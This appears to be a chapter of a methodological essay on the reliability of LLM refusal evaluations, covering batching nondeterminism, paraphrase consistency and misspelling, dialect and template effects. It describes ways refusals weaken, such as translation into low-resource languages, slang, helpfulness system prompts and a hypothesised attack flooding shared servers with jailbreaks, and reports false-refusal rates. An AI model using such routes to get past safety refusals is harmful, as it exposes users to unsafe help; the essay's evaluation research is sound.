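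The effect of server load depends on the number format. Token scores between 16 and 32 come in steps of 0.125 in BF16 and 0.016 in FP16, both 16-bit formats, and 0.000002 in 32-bit format. Two tokens with nearly equal scores can easily swap ranks in the coarser formats. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports different greedy answers from the same model and prompt in BF16 and FP16 on identical hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all the variation.

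That precision takes a lot of computing resources, so Du and colleagues tried recomputing only the last layer in 32 bits, and only when the top two tokens had similar scores. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of exactly matching answers by 22 to 36 percentage points. It stopped helping at batch sizes of 8 and above, where most of the error came from earlier layers.

Suppose a model starts its reply with either a refusal or "Sure", and the refusal's logit is one FP16 step higher when the request runs alone but one step lower in a batch. Greedy decoding then gives a refusal alone and an answer in the batch. Under sampling at temperature 1, the probability of a refusal falls only from 50.4% to 49.6%, or from 53% to 47% with the larger steps of BF16. So rounding can reverse a single greedy answer while barely changing the refusal rate over many samples.

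Most differences in output caused by server load come too late in the text to affect a refusal. Chugh reports in *Batch-Invariant Kernels* that Thinking Machines sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. By then a model has normally either refused or started to help.

Outputs from commercial services vary too. *The Great Pretender* (2026) sent prompts ten times each at temperature 0 and found exact-match rates of 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Batching may be the cause, but the test can't distinguish it from other differences between calls.

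### A local test with three small models

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) uses four linked studies to test whether batching changes refusals. The initial local test collected 31,410 scored answers from three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, all at temperature 0. Its main part compared each model's answer to a prompt sent alone with its answers to the same prompt in batches of 2 to 32.

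Some prompts tested safety, while others, taken from standard exams, tested capability as a control. Batching changed 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of capability labels. If it only disturbed the wording at random, the two rates should be about equal. Kadadekar also sent the prompts as a single list, to check that the timing of separate requests had not caused the flips, and 0.80% of safety labels changed. The two methods agreed 99.4% of the time, but this is weaker support than it seems, because two unrelated methods with these flip rates would agree on about 98.7% of safety labels.

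According to Chimeraforge, "safety" in these figures covers refusal and also questions about social stereotypes and common misconceptions, although the appendix to Kadadekar's paper lists the misconception questions under capability. A smaller rerun, on 187 prompts per model chosen because they were borderline, shows how much the broader definition matters.

| Prompts in the rerun | Comparisons | Labels changed |
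|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 390 | 12 (3.1%) |
| Social stereotypes | 390 | 10 (2.6%) |
| Jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of refusing) | 435 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Plain harmful requests | 390 | 0 |
| Knowledge exam | 600 | 5 (0.8%) |
| Science exam | 600 | 0 |

In the rerun, 1.68% of safety labels changed, four times the 0.42% rate for capability. But only 5 of the 27 changed safety labels came from requests that a model should refuse. For those requests alone, the rate was 0.6%, close to the capability rate.

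### Reading the flips by hand

One reviewer read 63 candidate flips from the local test and judged only 17 to be genuine. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as a refusal worded differently from the fixed phrases the automatic scorer searched for. An earlier check had traced five false flips to a single harmful request, where the model wrote "I can't" with a curly apostrophe and the scorer matched only a straight one.

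Unlike Larsen's judge, such a scorer always gives the same text the same label. It still adds noise to a batching study, because batching changes the text. In the rerun, between 7% and 11% of answers differed from the answer given when the prompt was sent alone, and each change of wording could cause a new scoring error.

Kadadekar's corrected rate is about 0.16%. That is 17/63 of the 0.6% automated rate in Banterhearts Research Lab's *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026), which summarises the underlying studies. The same fraction of the paper's 0.51% is 0.14%, the same as the rate for capability labels. Nobody corrected the capability labels by hand, so the comparison is not quite fair, but exam answers are single letters and leave less room for error. The apparent excess of safety flips could be due entirely to scoring.

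The direction of the flips is just as uncertain. Chimeraforge reports that 13 of 17 flips on harmful requests and jailbreaks went from refusal to compliance, a barely significant result (p = 0.049). But those 17 include the five apostrophe errors, and without them the count is 8 of 12 (p = 0.39).

### Fifteen models

The next study repeated the comparison on more models. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026) gives the results in two groups.

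| Models | Safety labels changed | Capability labels changed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 7 | 0.63% | 0.47% | 1.36 |
| Next 8 | 0.85% | 1.09% | 0.78 |
| All 15 | 0.75% | 0.80% | 0.94 |

The excess of safety flips disappeared, as expected from the manual review. Rates still differed widely between models, from 0.00% for TinyLlama to 2.39% for Phi-2, and the type of safety training did not predict a model's rate. A low rate does not always indicate robustness. SmolLM2 1.7B refused only 25 prompts when they ran alone, so it had few refusals that could change.

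Kadadekar recommends screening models by how often batching changes their text, because that frequency correlated strongly with the safety flip rate (r = 0.909). Part of the correlation is automatic, since the scorer can't change a label unless the text changes. The screen is still useful because comparing texts takes little compute and requires no judge.

No one checked these flips by hand. If the same share were false as in the local test, the average safety rate would be about 0.2% instead of 0.75%, and Phi-2's could be well under 1%.

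### Does it matter who else is in the batch?

If the content of neighbouring requests affected refusals, someone could flood a shared server with jailbreaks and weaken the refusals other users get. To test for this effect, Kadadekar sent each prompt alone and together with seven others, which were harmless requests, jailbreaks, a mixture, or requests likely to draw refusals. This composition test used the same three small models as the local test.

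No model's refusal rate moved by more than 1.06 percentage points, and none of the differences was significant. But the test could reliably detect only shifts of 4.7 points or more, about thirty times the corrected flip rate from the local test. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 143* (2026) also reports that the lab could confirm the intended neighbours for only 22.1% of the observations it checked. If all the others had run alone, an overall shift of 4.7 points would have required neighbours to shift the refusal rate by about 21 points in the confirmed cases. The test therefore cannot rule out a small effect, and possibly not a fairly large one.

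Few labels changed, but most of the changes were in the unsafe direction. This was true of 28 of the 31 changes in the three conditions with harmless, jailbreak or mixed neighbours, and Kadadekar gives a 95% interval of 75% to 97% for that share. The interval treats the changes as independent, but all three conditions share the same solo answers, so one unusual solo answer can count three times. In the 15-model study, 159 changes went towards refusal and 81 away from it, so batching does not seem to push refusals consistently in either direction.

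The scoring of the composition test is also unclear. Kadadekar's appendix describes a model judge for it, while *Technical Report 143* states that no such judge was run. The *Conclusive Report* projects from the mixed condition that batching could cause 24,000 extra unsafe outcomes per million prompts. It divides 11 unsafe flips by 468 prompts, but three models answered each prompt, so the projection should be about 8,000. Both figures assume that ordinary traffic resembles a safety benchmark.

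### Removing the batch effect

A kernel is a small program that performs one kind of calculation on a GPU. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) calls a kernel batch invariant if its output for a given input is bit-for-bit identical regardless of the batch's size, its other contents, or the input's position in it. vLLM, a widely used server program, has a mode that uses such kernels. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, this mode requires an H100 or a newer data-centre GPU.

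Kadadekar took 55 answers whose labels had changed in the local test and ran them again on an H100, once in standard mode and once in batch-invariant mode.

| Mode | Texts changed | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25 of 55 | 22 of 55 |
| Batch invariant | 0 of 55 | 0 of 55 |

The 22 flips among 55 candidates don't show how often flips normally occur, because every candidate was selected for having flipped before. The comparison between the modes is still valid because both used the same candidates. Some of the 22 may be scoring errors, but changes in the text can be detected without a scorer, and those also fell to zero. This is good evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused the flips on this server, though it covers only one version of vLLM and the same three small models.

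In standard mode, the text did not change for 30 of the 55 candidates, although each had flipped on the original machine. Which requests flip seems to depend on the hardware and software as well as the model.

### A condition nobody recorded

In generalizability theory, batch size is a facet even if the evaluator doesn't record it. If batch size varies during an evaluation, its effect becomes part of the residual, along with sampling noise and judge errors. If every request runs alone, batch size has only one level, and Brennan's "problem of one" applies.

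If a share f of 0/1 labels differs between two conditions, the error variance is about f/2. Kadadekar's corrected rate of 0.16% gives an error variance of 0.0008, about one seventy-fifth of the run variance of 0.06 estimated for Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1. Even Phi-2's uncorrected rate gives only 0.012. So batching would hardly affect Φ in most evaluations, at least with models like these. Other serving choices can matter far more. In Chimeraforge's rerun, compressing Qwen 2.5 1.5B from 8 bits per weight to roughly 2 lowered its average refusal score on 55 harmful prompts from 0.80 to 0.20.

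A flip rate of 0.16% amounts to less than one label on a benchmark of 500 requests, but for a request that does flip, the batch size may determine whether the model refuses. A batch-invariant server would give a consistent answer. When two tokens are nearly tied, though, the choice between them is still close to arbitrary, and another GPU or number format might reverse it. Sampling such a request repeatedly would show how close it is to the boundary between refusing and complying, which a single reproducible answer can't show.

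Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the batch size and kernels that the product will use, and using capability prompts as a control. To limit the judging work, an evaluator can run every prompt both alone and in a batch and compare the texts first. Identical texts can share one label, which also prevents flips caused by the judge labeling the same text differently. At the rates in the rerun, a benchmark of 500 requests would leave about 35 to 55 differing pairs to read for each batch size.

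## Saying the same thing in other words

Two users with the same question rarely type the same sentence. Repeated runs and batch-invariant servers show whether a model treats one exact text consistently, but an evaluator usually wants to know whether the model treats different wordings of the same question consistently.

### Two thousand requests and their paraphrases

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built ParaGuard to test whether models accept one phrasing of a harmless request and refuse another. They drew 2,000 requests at random from three public benchmarks and generated five paraphrases of each. The paraphrases replace individual words, change the formality, soften or harden a sensitive keyword, or rewrite the whole sentence.

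Each paraphrase had to pass three automatic filters. The first used a small model called an encoder to turn the original and the paraphrase into lists of numbers, known as embeddings. The cosine of the angle between the two embeddings had to be at least 0.60, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The second filter removed near copies, those with a character overlap above 0.90. The third kept only paraphrases that a set of moderation models gave a risk score between 0.30 and 0.70, which excluded those that looked entirely safe as well as those that looked dangerous. ParaGuard therefore contains mostly borderline wordings, which models presumably refuse more often than ordinary harmless requests.

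The final collection has 10,724 prompts, including the originals. Nine models answered each prompt once at temperature 0, after a fixed safety instruction. A keyword rule counted any answer containing a phrase such as "sorry" or "cannot" as a refusal.

| Model | False refusal rate | Confusion Index | Confusion Rate | Confusion Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% | 0.028 |
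| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.9% | 0.029 |
| o3 | 8.1% | 0.743 | 29.7% | 0.030 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 0.754 | 41.3% | 0.031 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 0.715 | 20.7% | 0.040 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% | 0.038 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% | 0.034 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% | 0.033 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 0.683 | 2.5% | 0.035 |

### What the confusion indices measure

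The last three columns are meant to show how inconsistent the refusals are. For each refused prompt r, the software finds the five accepted prompts with the most similar embeddings. It then gives each pair of an accepted prompt a and the refused prompt r a confusion score:

CS(a, r) = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Drift is the average distance between the embeddings of the two prompts' tokens. Probability shift is the average difference in the probability the model assigns to each successive token. Perplexity measures how improbable a whole text is according to the model, and the contrast is the difference between the two prompts' perplexities, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

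Each refused prompt's index, CI(r), is the average over its five pairs. The Confusion Index in the table is the mean of CI(r) over all refused prompts. The Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts with a CI(r) of at least 0.75, and the Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of CI(r).

Anonto and colleagues argue that these figures show differences that refusal rates miss. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refuse equally often, but their Confusion Rates are 40.9% and 0.4%. Much of that gap comes from the cut-off of 0.75. The models' average scores are 0.737 and 0.670, so the cut-off lies near the middle of Mistral's scores and above nearly all of Qwen's. If the scores followed a normal curve, their means and standard deviations alone would predict rates of about 37% and 1%.

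A more basic problem is that the score increases with the difference between the two prompts. If a model accepted a prompt and refused an identical copy, all three terms would be zero, even though the inconsistency could not be clearer. A high score means that the refused prompt is, to the model, quite different from the accepted ones, which if anything makes the different treatment easier to understand.

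The neighbours also come from all accepted prompts in the collection, not just from paraphrases of the same request. If a model refuses every wording of a request, it is perfectly consistent on that request, but the software still gives each refusal a confusion score by comparing it with accepted versions of other requests. This must happen often for the Llama 2 models, which refuse about six prompts in ten.

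A finding about risk has similar weaknesses. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Mistral 7B refuses more coherently near real risk, because they found a Confusion Rate of about 28% among its refusals of risky-looking paraphrases and about 60% among its refusals of safer ones. The 28% figure is 5 of 18 refusals, a small sample. A low-risk group whose paraphrases shared few characters with the originals also had a low rate, 3 of 11 (27%), so character overlap explains the pattern at least as well as risk does.

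### Similar sentences with different meanings

All of this assumes that the paraphrases are requests for the same thing, and a cosine of 0.60 is weak evidence for that. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) describes a similarity scale on which 0.6 means that two texts are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information. The comparison is loose because a cosine is not a human rating, but the same threshold has also failed a direct test.

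Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a deployed safety check that treats a rewritten instruction as unchanged if its cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.60. The check caught none of 56 edits that broke the meaning. One edit, with a cosine of 0.96, changed an instruction to withhold a study drug into one to administer it. The lowest cosine among the 56 was 0.83, while faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, so a stricter threshold would not have separated the two groups well.

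Frias used a different encoder from ParaGuard's and a small set of examples, so his failure rate may not apply to ParaGuard. ParaGuard's limit on character overlap should also stop some one-word reversals. Paraphrases probably drop a qualification more often than they reverse the meaning. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), GPT-4o rewrote phrases in steps that moved further from the original, and the second step dropped the word "legally" from one of them. A model that explains how to do something legally may be right to refuse once that word is missing. Hardening a keyword, one of ParaGuard's methods, could easily have the same effect.

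### What to compute from the clusters

ParaGuard's clusters can still support a proper reliability estimate, if people first check that the paraphrases match. The score for one wording w of request r is

X(rw) = μ + ν(r) + ν(w:r)

where w:r means "wording within request". If a model refuses k of a request's n wordings, the variance within that request is

k(n − k) / [n(n − 1)]

The average of this quantity over all requests estimates σ²(w:r). To estimate σ²(r), the analyst subtracts σ²(w:r)/n from the variance of the requests' refusal rates, because those rates differ partly by chance when each is based on a limited number of wordings.

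Suppose three models each receive 2,000 requests, with every request worded five ways, and refuse 500 of the 10,000 prompts. All three have a false refusal rate of 5%, close to that of Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B, but their refusals are distributed differently across the prompts.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused in all five wordings | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Requests refused in one wording of five | 0 | 250 | 500 |
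| σ²(r) | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0 |
| σ²(w:r) | 0 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| Φ with one wording | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Φ with five wordings | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Chance that another wording of a refused prompt is also refused | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Model A is consistently too strict about 100 requests, and its developer could look for what they have in common. With model C, a user who meets a refusal can just rephrase. The last row requires only counting, and it describes the inconsistency more directly than a Confusion Index. The published indices don't show whether Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B are more like model A or model C, but the underlying labels would.

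If each wording gets only one answer, σ²(w:r) also includes run-to-run noise, and a second answer to some of the prompts would help separate the two. Filtering often produces clusters of unequal size, which need a mixed model instead of these simple formulas. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* fits such models with standard software.

### Separate wordings or shared ones

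ParaGuard's wordings are nested, since each request has its own, so nobody can ask whether "wording 3" raises refusals in general. Two effects that a crossed design would separate are added together:

σ²(w:r) = σ²(w) + σ²(rw)

In the earlier example of four requests in four styles, the style component was 0.014 and the residual 0.111. If each request had instead come in four wordings of its own, the analyst would have expected a single component of 0.125, the sum of the two. The dependability of a request's score would be the same, since Φ counts both parts as error. But the developer would not know whether to correct a general reaction to a particular style or many unrelated reactions to particular sentences.

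Nesting gives a more precise estimate of a model's overall refusal rate. With those components, 1,000 requests in one shared style gave a standard error of 0.12, because the style shifts every answer in the same direction. If each request has its own independent wording, the shifts average out and the standard error falls to 0.017. This works only if the wordings are independent. When one language model writes all the paraphrases, they may share a style that no analysis of the results can detect.

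A nested collection can keep some of the benefits of a crossed one. Anonto and colleagues record which type of rewriting produced each paraphrase, so an analyst could compare types across requests to find out whether hardened keywords generally raise refusals, even though the individual sentences differ.

### Nine ways to ask for a nursing home

Two studies from 2026 reuse the same wordings across many cases. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) asked the open model gpt-oss-120b to recommend doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and financial advisers in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. They used the same nine sentence patterns throughout, with three seeds each.

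The model never refused in any domain when asked to list a few well-regarded options by name. But for doctors and nursing homes, it refused 64% to 84% of the time when asked which provider it would pick for a family member or which it would trust most. An evaluator who had written only one of the nine question patterns could have reported that the model never refuses such questions or that it usually does, depending on the pattern.

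The published rates allow a rough estimate of the variance between patterns. For nursing homes, the average refusal rate was 40%, but three patterns produced no refusals and two produced rates of 64% to 84%. Even if the other four patterns had equal rates, the variance between patterns would be at least 0.09, out of a total variance of about 0.24 for a single answer. A nursing-home refusal rate based on one pattern would therefore have a standard error of about 30 percentage points, no matter how many cities the evaluator added.

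Instructions about the form of the answer also affected refusals. In a smaller test about doctors, demanding individual names instead of practices raised refusals from 22 out of 108 to between 61 and 68, while asking for a numbered list of names and practices did not have this effect. Such large effects may be specific to certain models, since the proprietary GPT-5.6 Terra rarely refused when Ibrahim and Zaki tested it with five of the patterns.

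Only 4% of the doctors gpt-oss-120b recommended matched a clinician in the right city, so a refusal would often have served the user better than a list of invented names. By that standard, the pattern that never drew a refusal would be the worst of the nine. Whether or not the model should have answered, a request for a list and a request for a personal pick leave the user with the same unverified names. That is a good reason to count the difference in refusals between them as error.

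Using the same wordings for every request makes the general effect of wording detectable, but estimating its size takes more than a few wordings. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulated studies with 210 answers and three phrasings of a scoring instruction. The estimated variance components were right on average but imprecise. For normally distributed effects, the relative standard error of the estimated wording variance is at least √(2/(n − 1)) with n wordings, which is 100% for three wordings and 50% for nine. Adding requests cannot reduce the error below this minimum.

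Wording can also have a small effect on average but a large one for a particular model and task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models on three harmless labelling tasks in nine prompt versions, which combined three phrasings with three answer formats. Wording influenced false refusals less than the choice of model, task or persona did. But when the task was to rate how offensive a text is, Qwen 1.5 32B refused 52% of prompts that left the form of the answer open, compared with an average of 17% over all formats. If each format made up a third of the prompts, the model must have refused almost none in the two stricter formats.

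By the same calculation, Llama 2 13B changed in the opposite direction, refusing 74% with the open format and about 94% with the stricter ones. Opposite changes like these partly cancel in an overall figure, but they still affect comparisons between models. The gap between these two models is 22 points with the open format and about 94 with the stricter ones.

### Paraphrasing a lawyer's introduction

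In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) put the same introductions in front of 1,000 harmless requests on sensitive topics. When the user claimed to be legal counsel for a national supreme court, refusals rose from 7.3% to 13.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 10.7% to 21.8% for Gemma 4 E4B and from 5.6% to 12.2% for Apertus 8B. Qwen 3 8B's rate hardly changed. Because every request appeared with and without the introduction, the researchers could use McNemar's test, which compares how many requests changed label in each direction and leaves out the rest.

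They then reworded the introductions, keeping the length and style similar, and repeated the test on 200 English requests about sexual topics.

| Model | Introduction | Refusals out of 200 under the two wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Defence lawyer | 11 and 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supreme court | 15 and 16 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Supreme court | 34 and 43 |
| Apertus 8B | Defence lawyer | 34 and 57 |
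| Apertus 8B | Supreme court | 29 and 55 |

With the new wordings, refusals stayed well above the level without an introduction, which is reliable evidence that a legal role increases refusals in these models, at least for this topic. Kucherenko and colleagues also state that exact phrasing does not significantly affect the results. That claim is too strong for Apertus, whose refusals rose by 23 and 26 out of 200 with the new wordings, differences that chance is unlikely to explain. The size of the increase from a legal role is therefore much less certain, and two wordings are too few to put a useful error bar on it.

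### When are paraphrases exchangeable?

Averaging over paraphrases makes sense only if they are exchangeable, meaning the evaluator would accept any one in place of another. Exchangeable wordings can still produce different refusal rates, and those differences are the error the study is trying to measure. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* requires variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. By that standard, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' three phrasings are exchangeable, but their three answer formats are not.

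In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested whether models abandon correct answers to factual questions when a user objects. They wrote five wordings for each of four kinds of objection: a plain one, an appeal to authority, an emotional one and an appeal to other people's opinions. Each question got one wording of each kind, assigned by a fixed rule that works like a random draw. This design averages over wordings without extra model calls, but it cannot show how a model's responses to the same question differ between two wordings of one kind.

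A reply counted as abandonment if it no longer committed to any answer, which is close to a refusal. The original wordings led to abandonment 0.9% of the time, but three of the four new sets of wordings did so 25% to 30% of the time. The new wordings had dropped an explicit request to reconsider or double-check. Without it, models often responded to the objection itself, for instance by replying that they had no friends when told that their friends disagreed.

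A second round of grading separated objections to the premise from real withdrawals. Depending on the model, the objections made up between 50% and 99% of the apparent withdrawals. The wordings had changed what the model was asked to do, so it would have been a mistake to treat the differences between them as random error.

An earlier result also did not hold with five wordings. Using one sentence for each kind of objection, Aamir and Bin Adil had found four times as many questions where Llama 3.2 1B gave way only to the emotional objection as questions where it gave way only to the plain one. With five wordings of each, the counts were 30 and 35, so the original difference came from the two particular sentences they had used.

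Evaluators should decide which paraphrases are exchangeable before seeing the refusals. Otherwise they could discard any wording that gives an inconvenient result. Aamir and Bin Adil kept their flawed sentences for this reason and changed only how they graded abandonments. For a refusal test, people who don't know the results could read pairs of wordings and judge whether both deserve the same decision. If the wordings fall into distinct groups, such as requests for a list and requests for personal advice, evaluators can treat group as a fixed facet, report a refusal rate for each group, and estimate wording error only within groups.

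## Misspellings, writing style and the text around the request

Users misspell words, write in slang and ask in other languages, and the product they use adds its own text around the request. Studies of these variations often report only a refusal rate for each condition, and two equal rates can come from quite different sets of refused requests.

### One set of requests in many styles

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics, all phrased as instructions. It also includes 20 altered versions of each request, called linguistic mutations. GPT-4 rewrote the requests in six writing styles, and Google Translate put them into five languages. The other nine mutations use persuasion or codes, so they are closer to jailbreaks than to perturbations.

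Eight models answered these versions at temperature 0.7, and a copy of Mistral 7B trained on human labels judged the answers. It counted any answer that gave no real help, including nonsense, as a refusal. The table shows compliance (the share of requests a model did not refuse) and its change in percentage points under six of the mutations.

| Model | Original compliance | Misspellings | Slang | Uncommon dialects | Questions | French | Tamil |
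|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +5 | +12 | +14 | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 0 | +3 | +6 | −1 | +5 | +22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +8 | +5 | +3 | +2 | +5 | +33 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +1 | +9 | +10 | −1 | +8 | +34 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | +12 | −4 | −4 | −1 | +8 | +56 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | −2 | −4 | −1 | −8 | +7 | −22 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | +2 | −11 | 0 | −13 | +7 | −49 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | +1 | 0 | +12 | −11 | −1 | −41 |
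| Average | 36% | +3 | +1 | +5 | −4 | +5 | +4 |

French and Tamil have almost the same average effect on compliance, but Tamil raised it by 22 to 56 points in four models and lowered it by 22 to 49 points in three. Xie and colleagues attribute the decreases to those three models' poor command of Tamil. When a model can't help because it doesn't understand the request, this judge labels the response a refusal.

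A different definition of refusal can reverse the result. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which apparently did not count muddled answers as refusals, three models refused many requests in English but none in Yoruba. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell by 46 points. Translating a request is a fair perturbation only if the model knows the language. The paper recommends reporting how well a model understood the requests alongside any refusal rate.

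Many of the smaller changes in the table could be noise. If a mutation flipped 10% of the 440 labels, each equally likely to go either way, the net change would have a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, or about 4 if it flipped 20%. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding changed the compliance of six models by between −3 and +5 points. Given this much possible noise, the increase from misspellings is clear only for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, and probable for GPT-4o. Among the six writing styles, only technical vocabulary changed compliance in the same direction for every model, raising it by 8 to 19 points.

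### Main effects and interactions

A template or style has a *main effect* if it shifts the refusal rate of every request by the same amount. It has an *interaction* with the requests if it changes which ones the model refuses. The next two tables show a pure case of each, with refusal rates over enough runs to make sampling noise negligible.

| Main effect | Template 1 | Template 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
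| Request A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Request B | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Mean | 80% | 40% | 60% |

| Interaction | Template 1 | Template 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Request B | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Mean | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Changing the template moves every refusal rate by 40 points in both tables. The model refuses A more often than B under either template in the first table, but the order reverses between templates in the second. The sum of squares for requests is 0.04 in both tables. All of the remaining 0.16 comes from the templates in the first table and from the interaction in the second. For a single template, Eρ² is 1 and Φ is 0.2 in the first table, and both are zero in the second.

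A main effect distorts a model's overall refusal rate no matter how many requests the evaluator adds. An interaction tends to cancel out over many requests, so the overall rate can look stable while the model reverses its decision on many of them.

To tell the two apart, an evaluator needs the number of labels that changed as well as the net change. Suppose a share f of the labels differs between two conditions and the refusal rate differs by d. Then, for a large set of requests,

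σ²(template) ≈ d²/2 and σ²(interaction) ≈ (f − d²)/2

where the interaction term also contains run-to-run noise. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), typos flipped 27 of 294 decisions on malicious requests, 12 towards refusal and 15 towards compliance, which makes the main effect practically zero and the interaction term about 0.046. The same thing happens with answers in general. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) deals with refusals, but *perturber* (2026) used a science exam, where swapping easily confused words left every model's accuracy almost unchanged while altering about fifty answers per model.

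*SORRY-Bench* reports only d, the net change in compliance. Misspellings did not change GPT-3.5 Turbo's compliance rate, which could mean that no labels changed or that, for example, thirty changed in each direction.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* presented requests in five forms with the same meaning and found that no form was uniformly more dangerous. But a single form exposed only about half of the unsafe answers that all five drew from a model. It would have exposed all of them if every form had failed on the same requests, and about a fifth if the failures had not overlapped. Because the paper found no run-to-run variation, this is good evidence of an interaction between form and request. Three forms exposed 85% of what all five did, but that figure is circular in the same way as Larsen's agreement rates. Rewording also caused new refusals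 of harmless requests, at rates of 6% to 18%.

### Typing errors on top of dialect

*PARSE*, a master's thesis (Lacalamita, 2026), tested typing errors more systematically, mostly for their effect on answers in general. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek 7B recommended films and rated 1,411 scenarios in which someone shares a student's personal information. Software then added six kinds of errors to the prompts. Five kinds altered about 60% of the letters in 15% of the words, and the sixth scrambled the inner letters of every word of four or more letters.

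GPT-4o mini gave a usable rating for every scenario with typing errors, but misplaced spaces changed 43% of its ratings, mostly towards "unacceptable". A test that recorded only refusals would have found no effect on this model.

The thesis reports refusals only among answers that contained no usable rating. Many of these answers from Llama 3.2 were standard safety refusals, as if the scenario were a request to violate someone's privacy. The table shows what share of the model's answers had no usable rating.

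| Style of the scenario | Without typing errors | With typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 0% | 19% |
| African American Vernacular English | 0.6% | 45% |
| Indian English | 0.6% | 45% |
| Gen Z slang | 5% | 61% |

Dialect alone had little effect, but it more than doubled the effect of typing errors. If the two had acted independently, the combined rates would have been about 19% for the two dialects and 23% for slang. An evaluator who varied spelling and dialect one at a time would have missed this interaction between the two facets. For African American Vernacular English, Lacalamita found 625 scenarios that received a rating without typing errors and a safety refusal with them. These account for nearly all of the 639 failures.

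The size of the effect may be specific to this small, compressed model. The dialect versions also came from GPT-4o mini, not from people who speak those dialects. Different kinds of misspelling had very different effects. Doubled letters made 0.1% of Llama 3.2's answers unusable, while scrambled words made 65% unusable. An evaluator should use errors about as severe as those real users make.

### When a new form is a new request

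The questions in *SORRY-Bench* still ask for help, as in "Can you teach me how to build a bomb?", and six of the eight models refused them slightly more often than instructions. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) found a much larger effect when it turned requests to do something into questions about whether doing it is acceptable. Refusals rose from 52% to 88% across eight models. Someone who asks whether they may falsify data wants a judgment rather than falsified data, so the rewriting changed what the user wanted, and the 36-point difference is not measurement error.

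In the same study, stating the facts the user wanted to conceal raised refusals by 16 points, and stating the user's motive raised them by 8. Both changes give the model relevant information, so they are not perturbations either.

Dialect and stated identity also need to be tested separately. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) counted soft refusals, which are evasive answers that don't openly decline. They made up 28.6% of answers when a profile described the user as Black, but 5.3% when the user wrote in African American Vernacular English without a profile. For White users, the figures were 20.0% with a profile and 4.3% without one. The profile mattered far more than the dialect, although the two are often treated as interchangeable tests for bias.

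*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge people from their tweets. The model refused 42% of prompts with tweets in African American Vernacular English and 39% with tweets in standard English. When the template showed two tweets side by side, the model refused 11% for both dialects. Again, the text around the tweet affected refusals much more than the dialect did.

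### System prompts and missing markers

In a separate test, Xie and colleagues kept the 440 original requests but changed the template. They added a system prompt that stressed both safety and helpfulness, or one that stressed only helpfulness. In another condition, they removed the template's turn markers. The table gives compliance.

| Model | No system prompt | Safety prompt | Helpfulness prompt | Markers missing |
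|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 9% | 11% | 22% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 19% | 34% | 33% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14% | 2% | 10% | 44% |
| Llama 2 70B | 12% | 4% | 7% | 28% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 11% | 15% | 26% |

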